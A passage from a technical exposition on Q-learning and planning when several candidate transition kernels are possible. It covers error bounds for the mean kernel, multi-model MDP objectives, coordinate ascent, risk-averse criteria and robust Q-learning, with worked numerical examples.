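The largest true error is 2.56. Csáji and Monostori's bound, γδ/(1 − γ)² for rewards of size at most 1, is twice the simulation lemma's because it allows negative rewards, which double the possible span. If the mean kernel's values have a span close to 10, the span-based bound approaches 18 and Lobel and Parr's bound is smaller, so a user who has the table can compute both and use the smaller one.

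### Reward lost by following the mean kernel's policy

A wrong value matters less if it leads to the right action. The policy loss in a candidate is the candidate's optimal value minus what the mean kernel's policy earns there. It is the sum of two differences:

- the candidate's optimal value minus the mean kernel's optimal value;
- the mean kernel's optimal value minus what its policy earns in the candidate.

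The span-based bound applies to both differences, so the loss is at most γδ·span(V̄)/(1 − γ). With the cash-out option, the mean kernel's values are 3 and 0, and this bound is 10.8. The true loss is at most 2.263. Cashing out earns 3 under every candidate, so the second difference is zero and half of the 10.8 is unnecessary.

The factor of two can be reached, because a wrong kernel can make a good option look worse while making a bad one look better. Mastin and Jaillet construct a finite problem without discounting in which the first decision is between paths A and B. On path A, each step has a chance k of reaching a state with the highest possible future reward, but the estimated kernel sends this probability to a worthless state. On path B, the error is reversed. With k = 0.2, four stages after the decision and rewards of at most 1 per stage, path A is worth 3.28 and path B is worth nothing.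 Both appear to be worth 1.64, so a negligible bonus for choosing path B makes the policy lose 3.28, twice the error in each estimate. Mastin and Jaillet add that such extreme cases are unlikely in practice.

For discounted problems, their bound on the policy loss is 2γkR/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − k))), or 12.86 for γ = 0.9, k = 0.2 and R = 1. Csáji and Monostori get a bound of 648 for the same numbers. They first bound the error in the values and then apply the general theorem that acting greedily on values with error e can lose up to 2γe/(1 − γ). That theorem covers every possible pattern of errors and adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ). When the errors come from a wrong kernel, comparing the same policy under both kernels avoids this factor.

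The Q-table can also show that the policy loss is zero. If no entry is wrong by more than B, and the best action in each state beats the next best by more than 2B, the greedy policy is optimal in every candidate. In the example, the entries are 3 for cashing out and 2.89 for staying, which differ by 0.11, so the span-based bound guarantees the policy only if δ is below 0.0041. Cashing out remains best until a candidate's p exceeds 0.741, which corresponds to δ = 0.081, so the test is safe but about twenty times stricter than necessary here.

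An experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests how policy loss grows in less extreme problems. They built five environments by mixing one central kernel with random kernels, ran QAvg on the five, and measured the learned policy's return under the central kernel. The return was 35.42 when all the environments were identical. It fell by 0.62 when the random kernels had a weight of 0.4, and by 2.13 when they had a weight of 0.8. Doubling the disagreement multiplied the loss by about 3.4, so the loss grew faster than linearly. One likely reason is that a small error changes the greedy action only where two actions have nearly equal values, and choosing the wrong one there lowers the return only slightly. In their windy gridworld, the return stayed within 0.01 of 133.97 up to a weight of 0.6 and was 133.65 at 0.8.

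### Why the average of values is closer

Positive and negative errors partly cancel when one averages over candidates. To see how far, write X̄ = (I − γP̄)⁻¹ for the mean kernel's discounted visits. The definitions of X_P and X̄ imply

X_P = X̄ + γX̄ΔX_P.

Substituting this into V_P − V̄ = γX_PΔV̄ gives

V_P − V̄ = γX̄ΔV̄ + γ²X̄ΔX_PΔV̄.

Now average over the candidates with their weights. The deviations Δ average to zero, while X̄ and V̄ are the same for every candidate, so the first term vanishes:

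E[V_P] − V̄ = γ²E[X̄ΔX_PΔV̄].

This is exact for any fixed policy. Δ appears twice, so for small deviations the gap is proportional to the square of the spread. In the example, Δ² is 0.04 for both candidates and the average of X_P is 3.541, so the gap is 0.81 × 2.703 × 0.04 × 3.541 × 2.703 = 0.838. Replacing X_P by X̄ gives the second-order approximation, which can be computed without any candidate's own values. It gives 0.640, about three quarters of the true gap, because X_P is higher on average than X̄.

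Bounding each factor as before shows that the gap is at most γ²δ²·span(V̄)/(2(1 − γ)²). This quadratic bound is the linear, span-based bound times γδ/(1 − γ), so it is tighter only when δ is below (1 − γ)/γ, or 0.111 for γ = 0.9. In the example δ is 0.4, so the linear bound of 4.87, which also applies to the gap, is tighter than the quadratic bound of 17.5.

The quadratic rate is guaranteed only if the policy is fixed, not if each candidate's own optimal policy enters the average. For example, if cashing out pays exactly 2.703, both actions are equally good under the mean kernel. With candidates p = 0.68 and p = 0.72, cashing out is best at 0.68 and staying is best at 0.72, where it earns 2.841. The average of the two optimal values is 0.069 above the mean kernel's. With p = 0.69 and p = 0.71, the gap is 0.034, so halving the spread only halves the gap. For the fixed policy of always staying,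 the gaps are 0.0064 and 0.0016. The linear term arises because the average of the optimal values includes the gain from staying at the higher p but not the loss from staying at the lower p. Away from a tie, a small enough spread leaves the best action unchanged, and the gap is quadratic again.

No single policy can achieve the average of those separately optimal values, so the fairer comparison is with the single policy that has the highest average value across the candidates. The mean kernel's policy beats that policy under the mean kernel, so it can have a lower average only because of the two policies' gaps, which are both quadratic in δ for small spreads. In the original example, staying is 0.297 behind cashing out under the mean kernel, but its gap adds 0.838 while cashing out gains nothing, so staying is 0.541 ahead on average.

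The gap also depends on whether a candidate's deviations in different states occur together. Suppose the process alternates between two states, each of which pays 1 and has its own probability p of continuing. If a single draw sets p to 0.5 or 0.9 for both states, the gap is still 0.838. If p is drawn independently for each state, there are four equally likely candidates, with values of 1.818, 2.282, 2.848 and 5.263 from the first state. Their average is 3.053, so the gap is only 0.350. The mean kernel and the learned table are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart. In a robot simulator, a friction error shared by all locations therefore produces a larger gap than independent errors of the same size at each location.

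### Jin and colleagues' two lemmas

Jin and colleagues justify QAvg partly with a lemma that says, for any state and policy, the average of the policy's values under the candidate kernels is never below its value under the mean kernel. The optimal policy under the mean kernel would then maximise a lower bound on average performance. The running example is consistent with the lemma, with an average value of 3.541 and a value of 2.703 under the mean kernel.

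The lemma is false in general. Replacing every reward R by 1 − R keeps rewards between 0 and 1 but changes every kernel's value from V to 1/(1 − γ) − V, which reverses the inequality. In the one-state process, the reward is now 0 in state 1 and 1 per step forever after the process ends. The values are 8.182 for p = 0.5 and 4.737 for p = 0.9. Their average is 6.459, which is less than the mean kernel's value of 7.297.

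The proof in the appendix has no extra condition that rules this out. It expands the value into a sum over powers of the transition matrix, then assumes that the average of the candidates' kth powers is at least the kth power of their average in every entry. This is true for non-negative numbers, but not for transition matrices. For k = 2 the difference is E[Δ²]. Every row of Δ sums to zero, so every row of Δ² does too, and any row of the difference with a positive entry must also have a negative one. In the example, the average chance of still being in state 1 after two steps is 0.04 higher than under the mean kernel, and the chance of having ended is 0.04 lower. The sign of the gap therefore depends on which state has the reward. The average of the candidates' values tends to be higher than the mean kernel's value when the candidates that lead to better next states also keep the process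 in states where the candidates disagree.

A second lemma bounds the gap in both directions by γκ₁/(1 − γ)², where κ₁ is the largest sum, over learners, of the L1 distances between each learner's row and the mean row. Because κ₁ is a sum, it can grow with the number of learners even when the added learners only duplicate existing kernels. With one learner at p = 0.5 and one at p = 0.9, κ₁ is 0.8 and the bound is 72. With ten of each, κ₁ is 8 and the bound is 720, while the true gap is 0.838 in both cases. The proof compares one learner at a time with the mean, so it still works with δ in place of κ₁. The bound is then 36, and the span-based argument reduces it to 4.87.

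Jin and colleagues' proof that QAvg converges to the averaged fixed point uses neither lemma. Without the first lemma, the limit is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on average performance. The corrected second lemma still shows that the limit is close to average performance when the transition kernels are close to one another.

### When the candidates are estimates

The second-order formula also describes what happens when a user estimates a kernel from data. Each possible dataset gives an estimated kernel, and these kernels scatter around the true one with mean error zero. Errors in the kernel therefore bias the estimated value, even though the estimated probabilities are unbiased. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, worked out the bias for a fixed policy. If the reward does not depend on the next state, the estimated value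 exceeds the true value on average by about

γ²XQXR, with Qᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ/Nᵢ)(Xⱼᵢ − Σₖ PᵢₖXₖᵢ).

Here R is the reward vector, X is (I − γP)⁻¹ for the true kernel P, and Nᵢ is the number of observed transitions from state i. Q is the average of ΔXΔ when sampling errors in different states are independent. If the rewards are also known, the variances of the estimated values are approximately the diagonal entries of γ²XDXᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix whose ith diagonal entry is the variance of the next state's value after state i, divided by Nᵢ.

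For a one-state process with a true p of 0.7, the bias after N observed transitions is about 3.36/N and the standard deviation is about 3.01/√N. At N = 100, these are 0.034 and 0.30. Mannor and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias is rarely worthwhile, because random error is usually much larger. This does not apply to a fixed set of candidates, whose spread does not shrink with more data. In the running example, the variance of p is 0.04, which is what an estimate from about 5 transitions would have, and the gap of 0.838 is half the standard deviation of the candidates' values.

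Mannor and colleagues also treat the true kernel as random, with a probability distribution based on the data. This amounts to having infinitely many weighted candidates, and the same formula gives the gap between the average of the candidates' values and the mean kernel's value. The formula again assumes independent errors in different states, so it would underestimate the gap in the alternating example with a shared draw. The expansion is sure to converge if the error in the kernel is smaller than (1 − γ)/γ, the same threshold of 0.111 as before. It can also converge for larger errors, as in the running example, where successive terms shrink by a factor of 0.486 even though δ is 0.4.

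Mannor and colleagues applied the method to a mail-order firm that decides which customers to send each catalogue. The data covered about 1.72 million customers and more than 160 million transactions. The model had 64 states, based on how recently, how often and how much a customer had bought. Under the firm's existing policy, the estimated value averaged $5.88 per customer. When they divided the data into segments of about 1.5 million transactions, the estimates had a standard deviation of $0.28, or 5% of the value. With segments of 16 million, the standard deviation was still $0.16.

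The largest segments had 25 times as much data as the smallest, which had 0.66 million transactions. If sampling error were the only source of variation, the standard deviation should have fallen fivefold. It fell only from $0.35 to $0.16. The $0.16 figure is uncertain because there were few segments of the largest size, but the pattern suggests that the segments differed by more than chance. Mannor and colleagues found their variance formula less accurate on these data than on simulated processes, which they attribute to customers not following a true Markov process.

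Their formulas do not account for how the policy is chosen. They point out that maximising over policies can add another bias, because an action with little data may look better than it is. The linear gap at a tie shows the same effect. A later version of the work, *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, derives confidence intervals from the approximations.

### Kernels that keep changing

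If the kernel changes in ever longer blocks, the iterates may have no limit, but they can still end up in a neighbourhood of a fixed table if every kernel stays close to some base kernel. *MDPs in Varying Environments* calls a process an ε-MDP if each row of every kernel is within L1 distance ε of the corresponding row of the base kernel. The kernels can change at any time and in any order. With the mean kernel as the base, any sequence of candidates is an ε-MDP with ε = δ.

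Szita and colleagues (2002), in *Q-learning in Generalized ε-MDPs*, prove that the largest error of Q-learning eventually stays below any number greater than

2γMε/(1 − γ),

where M is the span of the base kernel's optimal Q-table. The usual conditions on visits and step sizes apply. The rewards must have finite variance and a mean that depends only on the state and action, and the rule that combines the values of the next actions must be a non-expansion that depends on neither the kernel nor the rewards. The ordinary maximum qualifies.

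The proof pairs each observed next state with an imaginary one drawn from the base kernel, so that the two coincide with probability at least 1 − ε. When they differ, the target is wrong by at most γM, so the average error per update is at most γMε. Because the update is a contraction, this also bounds the error in the whole table. Two rows at L1 distance ε share probability mass 1 − ε/2, so a better pairing would halve the bound.

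In the one-state example, Szita and colleagues' bound is 19.5. Kara and Yüksel's way of splitting the error gives a smaller radius. Whichever kernel is in use, the noise measured at the base kernel's table has a mean, given the past, of at most γ(ε/2)M in absolute value. The part of the error that comes from this noise therefore ends no larger than that, and the total error ends at most 1/(1 − γ) times as large. The radius is γεM/(2(1 − γ)), which is a quarter of Szita and colleagues' bound and equal to the span-based bound of 4.87. With the ever longer blocks described earlier, the entry keeps swinging between about 2.54 and 2.88, well inside this radius.

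Csáji and Monostori allow the rewards to change too, and require both kinds of change to be small only in the long run, so any finite number of large deviations is harmless. Suppose the kernels eventually stay within L1 distance ε of the base kernel, the rewards stay within c of the base rewards, and the base rewards are at most R in size. Their radius for Q-learning is

4/(1 − γ) × [γεR/(1 − γ)² + c/(1 − γ)].

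The bound holds under the classical step-size conditions, with noise that has mean zero and bounded variance given the past, and operators whose contraction factors all stay below some constant less than 1. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.4, R = 1 and no change in rewards, the radius is 1,440. It falls below the largest possible value, 10, only if ε is less than 0.0028. The bound is so large partly because the main theorem covers any sequence of contractions, not only Bellman operators.

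The paper's own example shows the drawback of such generality, which is that alternating between contractions can carry the iterates far outside the range of their fixed points. Two contractions of the number line have fixed points at 1 and −1, and each moves a point on the inner side of its fixed point to the other side, at 0.9 times the distance. Starting from 0 and applying them in turn gives 1.9, −3.61, 5.15 and so on, with the iterates alternately approaching 19 and −19.

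Raising the entries of a table never lowers the result of a Bellman operator, so Bellman operators cannot overshoot like this. Given the past, the mean target always lies between the smallest and largest targets that the candidates give for the current table. The entries therefore end up between two fixed points, found by always taking the least or the most favourable candidate at each state and action. In the one-state process, these fixed points are 1.818 and 5.263, however the kernel changes. With many states, the range between them can be wider than the range of the candidates' own values, because the least favourable candidate may differ from one state to the next.

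## Choosing a policy when one fixed but unknown candidate is true

An analyst with several fitted models usually believes that the same one is correct at every step, but does not know which. The averaged fixed point gives the values for a model that is redrawn at every step, so it can lead to the wrong decision in this case.

In the cash-out example, the learner follows the mean kernel and cashes out for 3, which is 0.541 less than the 3.541 that always staying earns on average. Someone who knew p in advance would cash out if p = 0.5 and stay if p = 0.9, earning an average of (3 + 5.263)/2 = 4.132, or 0.591 more than always staying.

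### The multi-model objective

A multi-model MDP has several candidate models with the same states and actions, a weight wᵢ for each model, and a starting state or distribution. The objective is the weighted average value, Σ wᵢVᵢ, where Vᵢ is the policy's expected return from the start under candidate i. Su and Petrik (2024) note in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* that the weights can come from expert judgement or a Bayesian fit to data, or can be equal.

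If the candidates differ only in their rewards, averaging the rewards gives an ordinary MDP with the same objective, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). Values are not linear in the transition probabilities, so averaging them changes the objective. *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues, 2018) also distinguishes averaging the model from averaging its values, but still uses the averaged model as one of three objectives, alongside the worst and best cases.

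An analyst can often choose a policy without knowing the exact weights. In the cash-out example, always staying beats cashing out whenever p = 0.9 has a weight above 0.343, so it is the better choice whether that weight is 0.4 or 0.7. Grand-Clément shows that a policy that maximises the objective with all weights positive is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well under every candidate and better under at least one.

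### Why the Bellman equation fails

For the policy of always staying, the average of values satisfies

V̄ = 1 + 0.9 Σ wᵢpᵢVᵢ.

An ordinary Bellman equation would have 0.9 × 0.7 × V̄ on the right, which is 0.310 too small. The candidate that continues more often also has the higher value, and multiplying the average continuation probability by the average value leaves out this correlation. Evaluating a policy therefore requires a separate value table for each candidate.

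Finding the best policy is harder. The policy has to take the same action in a state whichever candidate is true, and the best action depends on how likely each candidate is when the process reaches that state. Those likelihoods depend on where the process started and what the policy did earlier.

Suppose cashing out yields 4 instead of 3. If the process starts in state 1, cashing out is better, since staying yields 3.541 on average. Now suppose the process starts in an earlier state, whose only action leads to state 1 with probability p and otherwise ends the process. Arriving in state 1 makes p = 0.9 more likely, so staying is then worth 4.033 and becomes the better action. In an ordinary MDP, the best action in state 1 would not depend on where the process began.

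Jin and colleagues prove that the start distribution can change the best policy even when the candidates share the same rewards. In their example, an action in state A carries a penalty in both of two environments but leads to a very rewarding state B in only one. A process that starts in B visits A only in the environment where the action is useless, so the best policy never takes it. A process that starts in A should sometimes take the action, because the reward in one environment outweighs the penalty in both. The result still holds when they add a small probability of moving between the states, so that each is reachable from the other.

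These dependencies make the problem computationally hard. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that deciding whether one policy can reach a given average reward across a set of MDPs is NP-complete, even for episodes of three steps. Guaranteeing more than about 7/8 of the best possible average is also NP-hard. Grand-Clément notes that two equally weighted models are enough for NP-hardness, even if the policy can use its whole history. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the objective is the worst candidate's value. It shows that the finite-horizon problem is then complete for the class ∃ℝ, which lies between NP and PSPACE, when policies use only the current state and time. These are worst-case results, so problems that are small or have a helpful structure can still be easy.

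### Inferring the candidate from experience

A policy with memory can learn which candidate is true while it acts. Grand-Clément gives an example that amounts to choosing between two buttons, with a discount factor of 0.5. Under one candidate, only button A works, and pressing it ends the process with a return of 1. Under the other, only button B works, and pressing it ends the process with a return of 4. The wrong button does nothing.

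With equal weights, always pressing B earns 2 on average, and no fixed rule for the single state does better, even a randomised one. Pressing B once and then A earns (0.5 + 4)/2 = 2.25, because a failed press of B shows that A is the working button. Under the mean kernel, each press of B has an independent 50% chance of working, so pressing it again after a failure looks sensible. The mean kernel therefore values always pressing B at 2.667, although that policy earns only 2.

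In general, the true candidate is a hidden part of the state, as in a POMDP, but one that never changes. A policy can summarise its history by the current state and a belief, which is a probability bᵢ for each candidate. After taking action a in s and landing in s′, Bayes' rule gives

bᵢ′ = bᵢPᵢ(s′|s,a) / Σⱼ bⱼPⱼ(s′|s,a).

The pair of state and belief does have a Bellman equation:

J(s,b) = maxₐ [r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P_b(s′|s,a) J(s′,b′)], where P_b = Σ bᵢPᵢ.

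At the start, the belief equals the weights, so P_b is the mean kernel, which predicts the first transition correctly. The error comes from keeping the original weights at every later step, whatever transitions are observed.

Memory does not help in the original cash-out example. While the process continues, the agent observes only survivals, and each one makes p = 0.9 more likely, which strengthens the case for staying. Always staying is the best policy with or without memory, and no policy can earn any of the remaining 0.591.

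This changes if bad news arrives while there is still something to decide. Suppose the process breaks down instead of ending, pays nothing for one step and then returns to state 1, and suppose cashing out pays 8. Always staying earns 6.897 under p = 0.5 and 9.174 under p = 0.9, which averages 8.035. The mean kernel again favours cashing out at once, for 8. If the first step ends in a breakdown, the probability of p = 0.9 falls from 0.5 to

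0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.167.

Staying until the first breakdown and then cashing out earns 7.709 or 8.674, depending on which candidate is true, an average of 8.191. This beats every fixed rule for state 1, including randomised ones. It can still be improved: if the first breakdown comes after two survivals, the belief is 0.393, and staying until the next breakdown is worth 8.09, slightly more than cashing out.

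Su and Petrik prove that on some problems, every policy without memory falls short of the best history-dependent policy by an amount proportional to the horizon. The drawback of using memory is that beliefs about which candidate is true are continuous, and the number of reachable beliefs can grow quickly with each step.

A learned summary of the environment can replace the exact belief. Jin and colleagues gave each environment its own short vector as an extra input to a neural network, and trained the rest of the network jointly. In a new environment, they kept the network fixed and adjusted only the vector. The policy adapted within a few updates and performed better than when they adjusted both the vector and the network. This method requires some experience in the new environment, so it helps only if early mistakes are tolerable.

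### Coordinate ascent for policies without memory

Su and Petrik look for a good policy that uses only the current state and time step, because such policies are easier to understand and deploy. Their algorithm, Coordinate Ascent Dynamic Programming (CADP), requires the transition probabilities of every candidate, so it is a planning method rather than a form of Q-learning. For a finite horizon, it works as follows:

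1. Start with any policy.
2. Going forward in time, compute the joint probability that candidate i is true and the process is in state s at time t under the current policy. At the start, this is wᵢ times the probability of starting in s. Each later value follows from the previous one by applying Pᵢ and the policy.
3. Going backward from the last step, choose in each state the action with the largest sum of these probabilities times the candidates' own Q-values. The Q-values assume the new decisions at later steps.
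4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average return stops rising.

The probabilities in step 2 play the same role as the visit weights in Q-learning's limit. Q-learning mixes the kernels using those weights and learns a single value table, whereas CADP keeps a separate table for each candidate, so each candidate's values stay matched to its transitions.

The average return is linear in the decisions made at one time step if all other decisions stay fixed. Step 3 therefore finds the best decisions for that time step exactly, and the return never falls. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so the algorithm stops. When it does, changing any single decision would not raise the return, but changing several at once might.

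This can go wrong in the cash-out example. If CADP starts with the policy of always cashing out, the process never reaches the second step. All the joint probabilities there are zero, so every action ties and the algorithm may keep the old one. If it does, then at the first step it compares cashing out, which is worth 3, with staying once and cashing out next, which is worth 2.89, as under the mean kernel. It therefore stops with the policy of always cashing out.

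Su and Petrik start CADP from the policy found by Weight-Select-Update (WSU), an earlier method by Steimle and colleagues that uses the original weights at every time step. In this example, WSU's policy also cashes out at every step, so CADP could get stuck there too. A randomised starting policy reaches later steps, where p = 0.9 has become more likely. With a horizon of at least five steps, CADP then finds the policy of staying until the last step. A user should therefore try several starting policies, including a randomised one.

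Su and Petrik tested CADP on five problems. They drew candidate models from a distribution fitted to data, computed policies on one sample of models and measured average returns on another. One problem is Riverswim, a standard test of exploration with 20 states. Two are population problems about pest control, with 51 states and either 1,000 or 100 training models. The other two concern inventory and HIV treatment. The horizon was 15 steps for HIV and 50 for the rest.

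| Method | Riverswim | Population | Small population | Inventory | HIV (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADP | 204 | −361 | −1,067 | 323 | 42 |
| WSU | 203 | −542 | −1,915 | 323 | 42 |
| Mean kernel's policy | 201 | −704 | −2,147 | 323 | 42 |
| MixTS (uses history) | 167 | −1,761 | −2,857 | 327 | −1 |
| True model known | 210 | −168 | −882 | 332 | 53 |

The last row is the average of the candidates' own optimal values, like the 4.132 in the cash-out example. It may be unreachable for any policy that does not know the model. CADP closes 85% of the gap between the value of the mean kernel's policy and this average on the small population problem, and 64% on the larger one. It gives no visible gain on the inventory and HIV problems.

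MixTS, which samples a plausible model from its current belief and acts as if that model were true, beat CADP on the inventory problem but did much worse on the others. Two POMDP solvers did not finish within 900 minutes on three of the five problems. An optimal history-dependent policy is never worse than an optimal policy without memory, so these results show the limits of particular approximations, not of using memory.

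CADP took between 2.5 and 26 times as long as solving the mean kernel's MDP. The longest run was about 70 minutes, so the extra computation is worthwhile for problems of this size when the policy matters. For three of the starting policies tried on the small population problem, including a random one, the returns were almost identical from the third iteration on. The trap in the cash-out example is possible, but it did not appear in these runs.

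### Between the average and the worst case

Always staying has the higher average but earns only 1.818 if p = 0.5, while cashing out guarantees 3. Someone who dislikes this exposure may prefer to cash out. Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, give a criterion with an adjustable aversion to model uncertainty. Written for rewards instead of costs, it maximises

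−(1/β) ln Σ wᵢ exp(−βVᵢ), with β > 0.

For small β, this is approximately the average of the values minus β/2 times their variance across candidates. It approaches the average as β tends to zero, and the value under the worst candidate as β grows. Only differences between candidates count as risk, because the expected value Vᵢ already averages over the randomness of a run under one candidate.

The same criterion also equals the lowest value of Σ vᵢVᵢ + D(v‖w)/β over all alternative weights v, where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far v is from w. The second term penalises moving away from w, and a larger β makes the penalty smaller. Bäuerle and Rieder prove that an optimal policy also maximises the plain average for some more pessimistic set of weights. Once those weights are known, the belief-based Bellman equation can find candidates for the best policy.

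For example, suppose a statistician must decide whether a success probability is 1/3 or 2/3. Each observation adds a loss of 1, and a wrong decision adds a loss of 10. If the initial belief in 1/3 is 0.1 and β is 0.1, the pessimistic belief is 0.232. Another observation is worthwhile only for beliefs between 0.433 and 0.567, so the statistician decides at once under both the initial and the pessimistic belief.

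In the cash-out example, always staying scores above 3 until β reaches 0.39, after which cashing out scores higher. Randomising between the two can score higher than either. At β = 0.39, a policy that commits to staying with probability 0.48 and otherwise cashes out earns an average of 2.43 under one candidate and 4.09 under the other, and scores 3.13. Randomising helps because it reduces the difference between the candidates' averages, and the criterion penalises only that difference.

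This contradicts one part of Bäuerle and Rieder's theorem, which states that some deterministic policy is always optimal. They show that a deterministic policy is optimal for the pessimistic weights. In the example, those weights give p = 0.9 a probability of 0.343. Staying and cashing out tie at that probability, but neither action alone is optimal for the original criterion. Anyone who computes a deterministic policy this way should check its score directly.

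Bäuerle and Rieder also treat Average Value at Risk, which averages over only the worst share of the candidates' probability. In the example, cashing out is the better of the two pure choices when that share is 76% or less. This version may be easier to explain, because the user chooses a share instead of a value for β. At the extreme, both criteria lead to the worst-case problem, which needs a different kind of learning.

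### When the mean kernel is good enough

The mean kernel is exact if a new candidate takes effect at every step, or if the candidates differ only in their rewards. It is also exact for a decision whose consequences end after one transition. Errors begin at the second transition, so a short horizon or heavy discounting limits them. For the policy of always staying, the gap between the average of values and the mean kernel's value is 0.838 at γ = 0.9 but only 0.037 at γ = 0.5.

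A small spread helps for a similar reason, since the gap for a fixed policy shrinks with the square of the spread. If the two equally likely values of p are 0.6 and 0.8, always staying averages 2.873, so cashing out is the right choice. The mean kernel's policy remains best until the values are more than 0.129 away from 0.7, a spread of about 0.26. This threshold is specific to the example, and a smaller spread would reverse the decision if the two actions were closer in value under the mean kernel.

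The user can calculate an upper limit on how much any policy, with or without memory, could improve on the mean kernel's policy. The limit is the weighted average of the candidates' own optimal values minus the weighted average return of the mean kernel's policy across the candidates. In Su and Petrik's inventory problem, the limit is 9 on a return of 323, so a better method could add at most 3%. In the HIV problem, it is 11,000 on a return of 42,000. None of the methods they tried there improved on the mean kernel's policy, but the calculation cannot determine whether a better policy exists or whether the whole difference is due to not knowing the model.

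## Learning values for the worst candidate in a set

Averaging over candidates requires weights. An analyst may have none, or may not accept a policy that does badly under a plausible candidate. The analyst can instead choose an ambiguity set, the set of kernels the policy should be protected against, and maximise the policy's value under the kernel in that set that is worst for it. This maximum is the robust value. In the one-state process without cashing out, the robust value is 1.818, the value when p = 0.5. Cashing out is worth 3, so a robust learner with that option cashes out.

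### The robust Bellman operator

The robust Bellman operator replaces the expected next value with the smallest expected next value among the candidates:

(T_min Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ minᵢ Σₛ′ Pᵢ(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′).

If the reward depends on the next state, it goes inside the minimum.

This operator is a γ-contraction, as in other generalised MDPs, because taking a minimum over candidates cannot increase the difference between two Q-tables. There is therefore exactly one robust Q-table.

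With the cash-out option, the robust Q-value for staying is 2.35, the same as under p = 0.5 alone. Cashing out is worth 0.65 more than staying under the robust values, and 0.11 more under the mean kernel.

Which candidate is worst depends on the rewards. If state 1 gives no reward and the ended process gives a reward of 1 per step, a high p delays the rewards, so p = 0.9 is the worst candidate and the robust value is 4.737. In larger problems, the worst candidate can also change as the table changes, so a learner has to keep checking which one is worst during the run.

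### Rectangularity and its price

The operator takes a separate minimum in each row. This is justified if the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that the worst kernel may be chosen separately for each state and action. Rectangularity makes the Bellman equation possible, because a choice in one row doesn't restrict the choices in others. However, it also allows rows from different candidates to be combined into a kernel that nobody considered plausible.

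Consider again a process that alternates between two states, A and B, each of which pays 1. One candidate continues with probability 0.5 from A and 0.9 from B, and the other swaps these probabilities. Starting from A, staying forever earns 2.282 under the first candidate and 2.848 under the second. The rectangular adversary uses 0.5 in both states, which reduces the value to 1.818. If A also offers a cash-out worth 2, the robust learner takes it, although staying forever would earn more under both candidates.

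The rows that attain the minimum at the robust Q-table form a single kernel, and the robust Q-table is the ordinary optimal Q-table for that kernel. An adversary therefore gains nothing from being able to switch candidates at every step instead of fixing this kernel in advance. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, cite a related theorem by Nilim and El Ghaoui that it also makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary commits first.

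A user who knows the candidates' kernels can inspect the combined kernel. If all its rows come from the same candidate, as in the one-state process, rectangularity has not made the robust value more pessimistic. If the rows come from different candidates, the value may be too pessimistic when one candidate holds throughout.

Replacing a finite set of candidates with all mixtures of its members does not change the robust value. The expected next value under a mixture is a weighted average of the candidates' expected next values, so it is never below the smallest of them. Adding p = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to the example therefore leaves the robust value at 1.818.

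The same argument relates the robust Q-table to the limits of ordinary Q-learning. Each row of the mean kernel and of the visit-weighted kernel is a mixture of the candidates' rows. If the candidates share the same rewards, every entry of the robust Q-table is at most the corresponding entry in either kernel's optimal Q-table.

### An algorithm for a finite list of candidates

Sester and Decker give a Q-learning algorithm for a finite list of candidates. It requires a simulator for each one, but not the transition probabilities or the reward function. In the version of November 2026, the table can start anywhere. All candidates start with the same estimated kernel, for example a uniform one, and with estimated mean rewards of zero. Each iteration then works as follows:

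1. In the current state s, the behaviour policy picks an action a.
2. For each candidate, the learner adds the estimated mean reward to the discounted expected next value under the estimated kernel. It selects the candidate with the lowest total, using only samples from earlier iterations.
3. The learner draws a new next state and reward from every candidate's simulator at (s,a).
4. The selected candidate's new sample updates Q(s,a) by the usual rule, and its next state becomes the current state.
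5. The samples from all the simulators update the estimated kernels and mean rewards, and the visit counter for (s,a) rises by one.

Suppose that, after ten visits to the stay action in the cash-out example, the process has continued five times under one candidate and nine times under the other. If state 1 currently has value 3, the two totals are 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 2.35 and 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 3.43. The learner selects the first candidate because its total is lower. The new target is 3.7 if the process continues in that candidate's simulator and 1 if it ends.

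The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because using the same samples both to identify the worst candidate and to measure its value would make the result too low on average. Taking a minimum tends to select candidates whose samples happened to be low. Here the selection comes first, so the new target is an unbiased sample for the selected candidate.

With N candidates, each iteration requires N simulator calls, and storing the estimated kernels takes N times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The algorithm is therefore practical only with few candidates and a moderate number of states. A user who already knows the kernels and rewards can compute the values without sampling by applying the robust operator repeatedly.

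### Convergence and a computable error bound

The table converges to the robust Q-table with probability 1 under the classical conditions on visits and step sizes. The rewards must be bounded and determined by the state, action and next state. The behaviour policy may depend on the learner's history.

With infinitely many visits, the estimated kernels converge, so the error from selecting the wrong candidate vanishes. The average target then approaches the robust operator's output, and the usual contraction argument applies. Unlike in ordinary Q-learning with persistent draws, the behaviour policy does not affect the limit, because the learner estimates each candidate separately instead of mixing their transitions.

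Choosing actions at random does not guarantee that the learner visits every state, since some states may be unreachable under the selected candidates. Sester and Decker therefore also allow the learner to draw a state-action pair uniformly at random in each iteration, and the same results hold.

They also give an error bound, which their paper writes with α for the discount factor. In this notation, with a probability the user chooses, no entry after T iterations is wrong by more than

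R_T/(1 − γ) + C_r e_T/(1 − γ)².

- R_T is the largest change in any entry when the user applies the estimated robust operator to the current table. It measures how far the learner is from solving the estimated problem.
- C_r is the largest possible size of a reward. The user can substitute any known upper limit.
- e_T bounds the L1 distance between any candidate's estimated and true rows. It depends on the number of visits to the least-visited pair and shrinks roughly like one over its square root.

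The bound holds for all T simultaneously, so a user can check it repeatedly and stop when it is small enough. It does not predict how quickly R_T will fall.

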